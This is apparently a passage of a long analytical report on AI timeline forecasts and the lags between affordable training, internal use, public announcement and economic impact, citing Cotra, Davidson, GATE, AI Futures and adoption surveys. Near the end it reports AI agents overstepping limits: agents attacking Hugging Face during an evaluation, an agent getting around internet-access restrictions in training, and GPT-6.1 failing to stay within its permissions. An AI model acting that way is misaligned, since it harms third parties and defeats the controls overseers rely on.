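The wording may have contributed, since the question for 2070 used the term "transformative AI" and the question for 2100 was only about output. Readers would think of AI scenarios when answering the first but might think of past growth rates when answering the second. In the tournament itself, 34 of the same superforecasters had given a median of 2.75% for growth by 2100, so the lower answer was not peculiar to the unpaid survey.

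If the 3% for 2100 is taken at face value, the required lag is about 70 years, because training has a 3% probability of being affordable by 2030. The 39-year figure therefore depends heavily on which of two questions about the same growth a reader uses. The order of the forecasts does not change, however. If 3% by 2100 is the better answer, the probability for 2070 should be 3% or less, which widens its gap with the 13% for AGI.

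Experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters, but their answers were less consistent. Their medians were 25% for AGI by 2070 and 16% for TAI by 2070, but only 10% for the same growth by 2100. Their predictions about computation led to affordability dates similar to the superforecasters', so on the same curve, AGI would have to arrive roughly 13 years after the computation became affordable, and TAI roughly 25 years after, to match these medians for 2070. In the tournament, experts who also took the survey had given a median of 16.9% for growth by 2100, which would be consistent with 16% by 2070, but only ten of them had answered.

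Among the 23 AI specialists in the survey, the medians were 20% for AGI by 2070, 15% for TAI by 2070 and 5% for TAI-level growth by 2100. The last two answers are inconsistent by at least ten points, because the probability by 2100 can't be lower than the probability by 2070. That inconsistency is larger than the five-point gap between AGI and TAI, so the answers don't show whether the specialists expected a long delay between AGI and its economic effect.

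## Davidson's takeoff model and GATE: from a trained system to widespread automation

The tournament survey didn't show whether respondents expected a delay between AGI and rapid growth or doubted that the growth would ever come. Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy and Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model are attempts to calculate what happens between AGI and rapid growth. In both, AI takes over work gradually, and the work it has already taken over affects how soon it can do the rest.

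### Tasks instead of a single system

Cotra's model has one threshold, the compute needed to train a transformative system. Davidson largely keeps her estimates for that threshold and adds a lower threshold. He asks how many years pass between when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value in 2020, and when it could readily take over all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. A plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts, but the physical repair doesn't.

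The 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. Davidson thought that a single success, such as self-driving vehicles, might account for 5%, and that AI could already be transformative at 50%. About half of the world's roughly $100 trillion annual output goes to workers, so a fifth of that work is worth about $10 trillion a year.

Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms, and AI able to do 20% of them would take 10^32. He considers any ratio between these two requirements from 10 to 10^8 plausible. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that getting from 20% to 100% might take two jumps of that size, which would make the ratio about 100,000. The relationship between brain size and intelligence suggests a ratio closer to 100.

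Automating a task also takes compute to run the system. One copy is enough to show that AI can perform a task, but replacing everyone who does it takes many copies. Cotra's affordability date doesn't require enough compute to run them. This requirement rarely matters in practice, because anyone who can train such a system has plenty of compute for running it. A cluster that completes 10^36 FLOP in a year does about 3 × 10^28 FLOP per second. Davidson's best guess is that a copy needs 10^16 FLOP per second, so the cluster could run about three trillion copies.

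Like the Direct Approach, Davidson's model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run from spending, hardware prices and the quality of algorithms. Cotra extrapolated all three from trends, whereas Davidson makes hardware and algorithms depend on the money and labour that go into research. He assumes that investors and governments "wake up" to AI's value once it can readily automate about 6% of tasks. The resources going into hardware research then grow by about 17% a year instead of 4%, and AI does a growing share of the research.

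A simplified version shows how much difference partial automation can make. If AI automates a share x of tasks, people can move to the remaining ones, which multiplies output by at least

1/(1 − x)

With unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, Davidson's best guess for the upper limit is

1/(1 − x)^3

Automating half of all tasks would therefore multiply output by between two and eight. The same reasoning applies to research, although the full model adds bottlenecks from machinery and compute for experiments.

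### What "readily" includes

Davidson says AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from doing the necessary engineering and changing how they work, and could finish this work within one year if they made it a priority.

Suppose the best AI of 2035 could handle an insurer's claims only after five years of rebuilding the insurer's systems, while the AI of 2038 could do so after one year. Davidson's date for this work is 2038. An insurer that starts in 2035 finishes in 2040, and one that waits for the 2038 AI finishes in 2039. A forecaster who dates the first AI that could ever do the job would say 2035 and count the next four years as deployment lag. Under Davidson's definition, three of those years are spent waiting for better AI and one is spent on adaptation.

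That last year comes after his date, as does any time the insurer spends on other priorities or waiting for a regulator's permission. A forecaster who wants the date of actual use should add these delays. Adding the whole historical lag of a technology such as electricity would count some of the delay twice. Part of that lag was the time factories needed to rebuild around electricity, and Davidson's definition excludes AI that needs so much rebuilding.

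The definition also brings the two thresholds closer together. It is hard to automate a fifth of a job because its tasks depend on one another, and the usual solution is to redesign the job. If there is only a year for the redesign, AI that can do part of the job has to be nearly as capable as AI that can do all of it.

Nobody can directly observe what share of cognitive tasks AI could readily automate, so Davidson estimated it from sales. In early 2023, estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion a year, and he concluded that the share was less than 1%. His simulations discard most combinations of assumptions that imply a higher share for the present. Like Cotra's argument from the absence of transformative models in 2020, this works only if use follows capability quickly. If firms take ten years to adopt what they could adopt in one, low sales in 2023 are weak evidence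 of what AI could do then.

### Davidson's dates

The table gives the model's estimates of when AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks. The middle column uses a slightly modified version of Cotra's distribution for the training requirement, and the last column uses a much lower distribution.

| Probability | Median requirement about 10^36 FLOP | Median requirement about 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
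| 10% | 2029 | 2027 |
| 20% | 2032 | 2028 |
| 50% | 2043 | 2033 |
| 80% | 2070 | 2044 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054 |

With the higher requirement, the median time from 20% to 100% is about three years, and the middle 80% of simulations range from less than one year to more than 12. With the lower requirement, the median is under two years. Davidson's single best-guess scenario takes about five years. After considering what the model omits, he kept a median of three years and gave a 20% chance of the transition taking more than 10 years.

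These dates mark a later event than Cotra's, because they require that the largest training run has used enough compute and that enough is left to run copies of the trained system. They still include no delay between developing AI and deploying it. Davidson's median is 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he gives for Cotra's model, even though he assumes that automating all cognitive tasks takes ten times as much training compute as transformative AI.

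### How early automation moves the affordability date

Davidson attributes about six years of the difference to early systems that speed up research and increase the money available for training. Faster growth in spending, even without automation, accounts for about two years. Using extra compute at runtime shortens his best-guess timeline by about five years. These figures don't add up to the ten-year difference because the effects overlap and the higher training requirement lengthens the timeline.

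A footnote in the Open Philanthropy report explains the effect of automation with a toy model. Let x be the share of the distance to full automation that remains. Without help from AI, progress has a constant speed of 1, so the last 80% takes 0.8 units of time. With help, the speed is 1/x, which doubles when half the distance remains and keeps rising. The last 80% then takes

0.8²/2 = 0.32

units of time, which is 2.5 times faster. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, the full model takes about 12 years to get from 20% to 100% without automation and five years with it, nearly the same ratio.

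In terms of D = A + L, this feedback makes A earlier. If full automation arrives in 2043, its lag relative to Cotra's 2053 is minus ten years. The lag is negative because earlier AI made the training affordable sooner than her model projected, not because anyone trained a system before they could pay for it. Adding a deployment lag to the 2053 date leaves out the effect of AI deployed before then.

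Full automation can also come before the required training run is affordable, because developers can partly replace training with runtime compute. A model can produce many answers and keep the best, or work on a problem for longer. Davidson describes a case in which the training requirement is 10^36 FLOP, but a developer trains a system with 10^34 FLOP and runs it on enough compute for 100 billion copies of the full 10^36 FLOP system. The smaller system might then do the work of one billion full copies, which could be enough to automate everything before anyone can afford the full training run.

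For a question about economic growth, the lag can be negative for a third reason. In the median simulation, two years before AI can readily automate every cognitive task, world output is already doubling every 2.4 years. Cotra defines TAI by roughly this growth rate. Davidson warns that these growth rates are too high because the model includes no delay in deploying AI.

Because of the same feedback, a deployment delay can postpone widespread automation by more than the length of the delay. In the toy model, scaled to match the 12 years, if research benefits only from what AI could do two years earlier, full automation becomes possible about 2.7 years later than with immediate use. If the final system also takes two years to deploy, its effect comes nearly five years later, because the delay has slowed both the system's development and its use.

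A ten-year delay in adopting AI in hospitals would hardly slow the next training run, but a delay in AI research or chip production could. Davidson expects only short lags in those two areas, where there are fewer regulations and no customers who distrust AI.

### GATE: investment without a diffusion lag

GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, starts in 2025 and simulates the whole world economy. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), takes the idea of a gap between partial and full automation from Davidson. Below a starting amount of effective compute C₀, AI automates only a small initial share of tasks, f₀. Above it, the share rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute C until it reaches 100% at T:

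share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C/C₀)/log(T/C₀)

Davidson's best guess is that T is 10,000 times C₀. If f₀ is close to zero, each tenfold increase in compute then automates about another 25% of tasks. The formula assumes that enough compute automates all tasks, including physical work, without robots.

Davidson assumes that spending rises quickly once the world recognises AI's potential. In GATE, a single imaginary planner instead divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary investment and AI to maximise people's welfare over time. The planner knows what automation will eventually be worth and invests in advance. This mostly removes the gap between what the world could spend on training and what it does spend, a gap that complicates comparing Cotra's dates with actual training runs.

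GATE treats construction time as a cost. Chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years to build and bring into production, so the planner pays more per chip when it expands capacity faster. For example, if the paper's cost formula has an exponent of 3 and a timescale of one year, adding compute at a yearly rate equal to the existing stock costs about 2.3 times the normal price, and adding it three times as fast costs seven times the normal price. A planner that values early automation highly enough can pay to get compute sooner, but for a real developer, factories may be unable to deliver sooner at any price.

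GATE puts all training compute into one continuous run that lasts for the whole simulation, so it has no date for completing a training run. Epoch AI admits that this is unrealistic but thinks it makes little difference, since compute grows so fast that the newest additions make up most of the total.

Adoption is nearly automatic in GATE because the planner uses AI for any task it can do, as long as the benefit exceeds the cost of the compute. An optional setting prevents people who lose their work to AI from moving to other tasks, which makes the remaining human work a tighter bottleneck but doesn't delay the use of AI. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, acknowledge the criticism that GATE doesn't explicitly model how technology spreads. They also define full automation as the point when AI can do every task, whether or not it is doing them all.

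Epoch AI's announcement, *GATE* (2025), reports that even under conservative assumptions the world can gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, or by about 2045. The economic gains arrive over roughly ten years, as automation proceeds. With the default settings, the model predicts rapid growth much earlier, including 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. Growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it has automated 50% to 70%. A forecasting question about rapid growth would therefore resolve before there is a system that can do everything, as in Davidson's simulations.

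GATE's investment figures are a good reason not to use its early dates. In the default simulation, the optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. It is still about 15% of world output after adding uncertainty about whether automation will stall and a penalty for research whose benefits go to competitors. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little, but aren't sure why the difference from reality is so large. They may be right about what would be best for the world, but a forecast of when training becomes affordable depends on what people will actually spend, and GATE's spending figures were wrong from the first year.

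Epoch AI advises readers to treat GATE's results as a description of how AI and the economy might interact, and not to rely on the exact numbers. GATE supports the claim that investment can come long before the economic returns. It provides no evidence that adoption is fast, because it assumes fast adoption. It also can't predict when a system will be released, because it doesn't model companies that might withhold one.

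### The case for slow adoption

Matthew Barnett, who later helped develop the Direct Approach, argued in *Three reasons to expect long AI timelines* (2021) that forecasters were neglecting how long AI would take to have a wide impact after it was first developed. Most technologies have taken decades, and he saw no reason to exempt AI. He also expected regulation to slow AI down, as it had slowed nuclear power. Finally, he thought people might be overestimating the capabilities that recent progress would lead to, as people in the 1950s and 1960s had overestimated what a chess-playing computer would lead to.

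Barnett had written Metaculus's question on general AI the year before. That question uses the date of a public description, so the deployment lag in his essay doesn't affect its answer. He could expect an early date on Metaculus and a late one for the economic effect without contradiction.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption as separate stages. They argue that the speed at which people and institutions can change limits adoption, however quickly the methods improve. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

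Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else gained little. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings around the flow of production and changed how they organised and trained workers, which took about 40 years. Hospitals face a different obstacle. Epic, a medical software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that performed well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test new tools slowly.

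Narayanan and Kapoor also question the evidence that people are adopting generative AI unusually fast. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used it, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Someone who uses a chatbot once a week counts as an adopter, even if their job has barely changed.

The electrification example is strong evidence about partial automation, where an organisation has to rebuild its work around a machine that does some of it, but weaker evidence about AI that can do a whole job. Such a system could receive the same emails and use the same software as the employee it replaces, so the employer might have much less to redesign. Davidson's two thresholds separate partial from full automation, and he therefore expects longer lags for weaker AI than for stronger AI.

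### Could AI speed its own adoption?

Capable AI could also do much of the work of adoption, such as connecting itself to old software, rewriting procedures, training staff and preparing evidence for regulators. Davidson thinks that AI well above human level might remove most deployment delays, so that its effect on the economy could grow faster than its abilities. Below that level, he expects its effect to grow more slowly than its abilities. He guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do more than 95%, but about ten years to go from doing 20% to doing more than 95%.

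Whether this reply succeeds depends on how much of the delay is work that AI can do. Suppose adoption takes ten years, five for engineering and reorganisation and five for decisions that people insist on making themselves, such as changing a law, settling liability for mistakes or waiting for trial results. If AI does its half ten times faster, adoption still takes five and a half years. For adoption to take less than two years, AI would also have to persuade people to decide faster, or competition would have to force them to. An insurer with no human claims staff could take customers from other insurers without waiting for them to reorganise, but it would still need a licence.

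Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore strongest in medicine, law and government, and weakest in software, where a firm can try a new tool and go back to the old one the next day. A single lag for the whole economy hides this difference. The lag also affects some forecasts more than others, since a slow health system can delay a growth threshold for years but has little influence on when somebody trains or announces a system.

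### Current adoption

According to the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, about 18% of firms were using AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, more than three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT.

If the share keeps rising by half a point a month, it will reach 50% in early 2031. New technologies more often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. A logistic curve, the simplest of this kind, drawn through the two figures reaches 50% in late 2029 and 90% in about 2035. Rounding in the survey figures alone could move the 50% date by about a year either way. Even at the straight-line rate, adoption would take less than the four decades factories needed, but the comparison favours AI because a firm counts as a user long before it has reorganised its work.

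The survey measures the share of firms that use AI, whereas Davidson's 20% is a share of tasks. The survey's figure would be higher if every firm used AI for 1% of its work than if a fifth of firms used it for everything. It also gives a small shop the same weight as a large bank. The survey can't show whether firms can adapt within a year, because it mixes firms that made AI a priority with many that never tried. To test that, researchers would have to follow the firms that made AI a priority and measure how long the changes took.

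It is more informative about whether better AI automatically brings faster adoption. AI's score on the FrontierMath problems more than doubled between the end of 2025 and September 2026, while the share of firms using AI rose by only four percentage points between the two surveys. Firms that already used AI may have started using it for much more, which this measure can't detect. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the figures better than a model in which firms adopt AI as soon as it can do the work.

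OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on compute has grown rapidly despite slow adoption. Investors fund it for future returns, as GATE's planner does, though on a far smaller scale. The affordability date can therefore keep moving earlier while most firms still don't use AI, which lengthens the lag between that date and any event defined by AI's effect on the economy.

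## AI Futures forecasts and recent releases: from internal system to public announcement

The milestones forecast by the AI Futures Project, a small group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, concern what AI can do inside the company that built it, so slow adoption by other firms hardly affects the forecasts. A company could reach all of the milestones while its customers still used older models. A Metaculus date depends on a public description of the system, so comparing the two groups' dates requires some idea of how long companies wait before describing new systems publicly.

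### Milestones inside the company

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a model that follows one leading company as AI takes over more of its research. Its main milestones are these:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace the company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Replace all its human researchers as well |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
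| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional |

Until late 2026, the group's headline median forecasts were for the arrival of the automated coder, an AI that the company would keep over all its software engineers if it had to choose. The company doesn't have to choose, so it could reach this milestone without any layoffs, new product or announcement, and even its engineers might disagree about the date.

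The model's calculations use a more exact version of the standard: if the company had the AI today, the AI alone would get as much coding done as the human coders would without any AI, using no more than 5% of the company's compute. A superhuman AI researcher must meet this standard and also match the company's best researcher in "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

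By definition, top-expert-dominating AI must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources. Davidson allowed firms a year to adapt. Neither this definition nor his model requires anyone to actually automate the jobs.

Like Davidson's model, the AI Futures Model has a requirement for effective compute, but the group doesn't base it on the human brain. The December 2025 version uses METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. The forecaster guesses what horizon an automated coder would need, and the model works out how much effective compute would produce it and when the leading company will get there. (The group also reports that newer data bring the median in Davidson's model forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.)

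The AI Futures model projects the compute a leading company will have, not the most that anyone could pay for, so its dates are not affordability dates. Since August 2026 it has also simulated the company's training run, because a better algorithm has no effect until the company trains a model with it. Adding a separate delay for training would therefore count some of that time twice.

### The medians and why they moved

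The table gives median forecasts from Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. The last two rows are for the superhuman AI researcher, which can't come before the automated coder.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
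| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

These medians come from wide distributions. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by mid-2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2085.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change in April mainly to faster progress in coding. Both forecasters had thought time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo lowered his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant doubling time of four months, the lower requirement alone moves the date about six months earlier, which is a large part of the shift in his median.

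This dependence on time horizons is a weakness. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one parameter, which determines whether successive doublings get easier, could move the automated coder's forecast arrival from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, compared with eight in METR's alternative.

In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways of setting the requirement. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers. A simplified version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20, so the remaining time is

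5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which gives about May 2028. His lower bound for current uplift was 1.04, from a METR study. Starting there moves the date to spring 2030, so even a very large disagreement about how much AI helps today changes the answer by only two years.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's August post objected that even a very large speedup of human programmers doesn't show that AI can work without them. If AI multiplies their output by 20 but produces nothing on its own, a company that fires them will have no output. The full model deals with this by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, which may be right but can't be confirmed from the uplift figures.

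All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring. He got a similar answer by comparing events with *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in April 2025. If events keep moving at 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. The same forecasters chose the parameters for every method, which makes the agreement weaker evidence.

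### Forecasts without deliberate delay

The August post also changed what the group was forecasting. The group's supplementary materials had implied that its dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. The group decided to assume in all future forecasts that progress goes "as fast as is technically feasible". Forecasters who had allowed for a slowdown would now give earlier dates, even without new evidence about AI.

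The forecasts still account for shortages of chips or data, because these limit what is feasible, but not for a government ban or a voluntary pause in training. Including delays to product launches would make little difference, since the milestones don't require a release.

A reader has to add a view about slowdowns to turn a conditional forecast into a forecast of what will happen. Brendan Halstead, the third author of the August post, gave a 60% probability of an automated coder by January 2030. If a deliberate slowdown pushed the milestone past that date in 30% of the cases where it is technically feasible, the probability would fall to 42%, and the median would move from before January 2030 to after it. Metaculus forecasts don't exclude slowdowns, so their dates should be later than the AI Futures dates even if both groups of forecasters agree about the technology and are forecasting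 the same event.

### The November update

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved the group's forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mostly because of METR's November report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The group inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

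All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". They give a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. A superhuman AI researcher must also qualify as an automated coder, so their median for the automated coder can be no later than 2027. Lifland's median is therefore at least two and a half years earlier than it was in April.

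The group based the new date on several calculations. A straight-line extrapolation of recent progress gives July or September 2027. Employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up give mid-2028, and Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks it has automated give late 2027. The group also kept only the simulations from its existing model in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. The median date in those simulations was February 2027.

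That last result deserves less weight than the others because the simulations that match the evidence had very low probability under the model, and the authors are still trying to work out where the model went wrong. The other calculations depend heavily on what happened inside one company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of the report most likely to contain evidence that the acceleration will stop.

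Mowshowitz is slightly more cautious than the group. He writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a little less than 50% likely, and warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

METR's report also shows why the internal period matters to forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, including Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times and rules out the possibility that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Someone looking only at public models could still argue for that single jump. People who relied on public releases were late to see the change.

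### How long recent systems stayed internal

The table gives dates for GPT-4 and seven models from 2026. Blank cells mark dates that are unknown or uncertain.

| Model | Training completed | Internal use | Announcement | Limited outside access | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | About September 2022 | March 2023 | | March 2023 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | March 2026, for testing | |
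| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | By June 2026 | By June 2026 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | By 7 August 2026 | By 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | September 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | | | 30 September 2026 | 30 September 2026 | By mid-October 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | | By September 2026 | 28 September 2026, by the press | | Planned for October 2026, then shelved |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | | By September 2026 | September 2026 | | None by 6 October 2026 |
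| GPT-6.2 Astra | | Before release | By 17 November 2026 | | 17 November 2026 |

GPT-4 is the only one of these models with a known completion date. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) puts the end of training in August 2022, about seven months before release.

The AI Futures Project dates the start of Claude Mythos Preview's internal deployment to 24 February and its release to 7 April, six weeks later. METR was testing an early version in March, so some outsiders had access before the announcement. Anthropic's staff had probably used earlier versions in experiments before 24 February, in which case the main abilities existed more than six weeks before the release.

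It is harder to tell how long OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra internally before releasing it. OpenAI warned on 7 August that it couldn't rule out a "critical" level of cyber capability in the unreleased model, and it began giving selected organisations access on 3 September, so its staff had the model at least 27 days before any customer. If Astra is the model that Sam Altman said was in training in March, training ended less than six months before release.

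Astra also shows that an announcement date can be hard to choose. The public knew from 7 August that the model existed and might be dangerous, but that warning was mainly about its cyber capabilities. A reader commenting on *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, published on 16 August, still wrote that little was known about Astra. September is the better date for a question that needs a full account of a system's abilities.

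OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to customers. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Both appeared that day in ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and the developer interface, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). GPT-6.2 may be a corrected version of GPT-6.1 or a separately trained model. Either way, customers got a newer model less than seven weeks after the start of October. A forecaster asking about GPT-6.1 itself would have to record an indefinite delay, while one asking about any system with similar abilities might record a delay of a few weeks.

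OpenAI has announced results from its mathematics model without releasing the model. It claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and on 6 October it published 722 manuscripts written by the same model. Mowshowitz, in *AI #190*, also describes OpenAI publishing solutions to hundreds of problems at once. If a model like this met all the conditions of a Metaculus question, publishing its results could set the date for that question even if OpenAI never sold access. Publication alone wouldn't meet the definition used by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which requires a commercial product.

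Google released Gemini 4 Argon in a more ordinary way. It announced the model and opened restricted access at the end of September, then released it more widely by the middle of October, so the announcement lag is about two weeks shorter than the release lag.

The known internal periods run from at least four weeks for Astra to six or seven months for GPT-4. They don't establish an average, because only GPT-4 and Mythos Preview have a usable starting date. They also don't show how often companies keep models secret, since the table would omit any model that never became public.

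### Reasons for holding a system back

Safety testing is the clearest reason for the hold on GPT-6.1. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions. GPT-4's system card describes how OpenAI also tested that model and changed it in response during the months before release. Such testing might take only a few weeks if the model passes, but a model that fails may need more training or may never be released.

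Security requirements can delay use inside the company as well. When OpenAI issued its August warning, it paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. Later it let only a small group of testers use the model's full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A forecaster who uses September as Astra's release date is therefore right about most of its abilities but overlooks that some of the most dangerous ones have no general release date.

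Security could become a stronger reason to delay release as models improve. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the methods for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. Keeping the model internal wouldn't prevent theft, though it would give attackers fewer ways to reach the model. A company that took the threat seriously might restrict even its own employees' access, so the lag would begin before internal use.

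Limited compute for serving users is a plausible cause, but it is harder to demonstrate. The chips that answer customers' requests can't train the next model at the same time, so a company with a model that is very expensive to run may wait until it has more chips or a cheaper version. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Rojas lists GPT-6.2 Sol at a quarter of the price of GPT-6.2 Astra. Improvements like these let a company serve far more people with the same chips, which is a reason to finish the cheaper model before a wide launch.

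Commercial motives can delay or hasten a release. A company may hold a model for a few weeks to launch it with other products, as it might with a pair like Astra and Sol. But waiting costs money. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion in early February 2026, nine months after its release. At that rate, six weeks without the product would have cost Anthropic nearly $300 million. With a long wait, the company may also lose customers to a rival that releases first.

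These delays overlap, so a forecaster shouldn't add them together. If safety testing takes six weeks and preparing the servers takes four, a company that does both at once needs six weeks, not ten. Forecasters can't tell from the release date which delay held up the launch unless the company explains.

### Pauses in training

A pause in training delays the system, and therefore its internal use and announcement. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. It paused because its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk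 training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the pause covered most training, testing and tool use for the company's most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, so the pause had no fixed end.

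OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 less than two months later, so this pause did not stop new releases for long. We can't tell from the launch how long training stopped, because OpenAI may have finished most of the work on GPT-6.2 before the pause. A pause in September might instead delay a model that would have come out in 2027.

These pauses all conflict with the August forecasts' assumption that progress is as fast as technically feasible. The November wording allows short pauses, since a company can stop for two weeks without a "substantial" slowdown. If each pause delayed the next model by its full length, a few pauses a year would add a month or two of delay. The effect could be smaller if researchers used the time for other work, or larger if the pause stopped experiments that several later models needed.

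### A far more capable system

Lags of a few weeks to seven months come from models that companies built mainly to sell. A company would have reasons to keep a superhuman AI researcher internal, since it would be very valuable if it could improve the company's next model, and selling access would help competitors improve theirs. Many of the researchers interviewed about automating AI research expected companies to keep such models internal. Governments might also forbid a release or require long tests first.

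Secrecy could still be difficult to maintain. METR's investigation of Anthropic described the effects of AI inside the company before Anthropic had released every model involved. A similar investigation could give the public a detailed account of a superhuman AI researcher while the company still had no plans to sell it. The announcement lag might then stay at a few months even if the release lag were indefinite. Employees could also talk to the press, and a company seeking investment might want to announce the achievement itself.

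The short time between models is another reason for short lags. The AI Futures Project told the reader who asked about Astra that it expects increasingly powerful models every few months. If one company holds back a model, it or a competitor may soon have another with similar abilities, as happened when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 and then released GPT-6.2. This does less to keep lags short if every leading company holds back its best models for the same reason, such as fear of theft or a common safety standard.

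Faster progress would also widen the capability gap between internal and public models, even if companies released them just as quickly. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, was rising by about 15 points a year when the AI Futures Project updated its model in August. At that rate, the index would rise about 1.7 points in the six weeks that Mythos Preview spent inside Anthropic, compared with about 3.5 points if progress were twice as fast.

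Under the November forecasts, a company could pass several milestones before announcing the first. Suppose it completes a superhuman AI researcher in May 2027 and keeps it internal for seven months, as long as GPT-4 took from the end of training to release. The public would learn of it in December. By then the company might already have a system that matched top experts at virtually everything, which the group gives a 35% to 65% chance of happening before 2028. The company's first announcement could describe that later system, and nobody outside the company would know when it had passed the earlier milestone.

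## How much of the disagreement the lags explain

Seven months of secrecy can explain some of a three-year gap between two forecasts, but very little of a gap of decades. Applying several lags to Cotra's 2020 curve shows how long a delay must be to change a forecast much.

### Lags of one, five and fifteen years

By Hadshar's figures, Cotra's best-guess model gives about a 46% probability that training is affordable by 2050. The probability for 2030 is 8%, so between those years the curve rises by an average of 1.9 percentage points a year. If TAI always follows five years after training becomes affordable, its probability by 2050 is

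46 − 5 × 1.9 = 36.5%,

and the median moves from 2052 to 2057.

One year is a reasonable lag for a developer that already has a finished design and a suitable cluster. Five years is enough to build a very large site, train the system and fix some problems. Building and training alone would hardly take 15 years, so a lag that long requires either a serious obstacle, such as missing data or strict regulation, or a forecast question about the whole economy.

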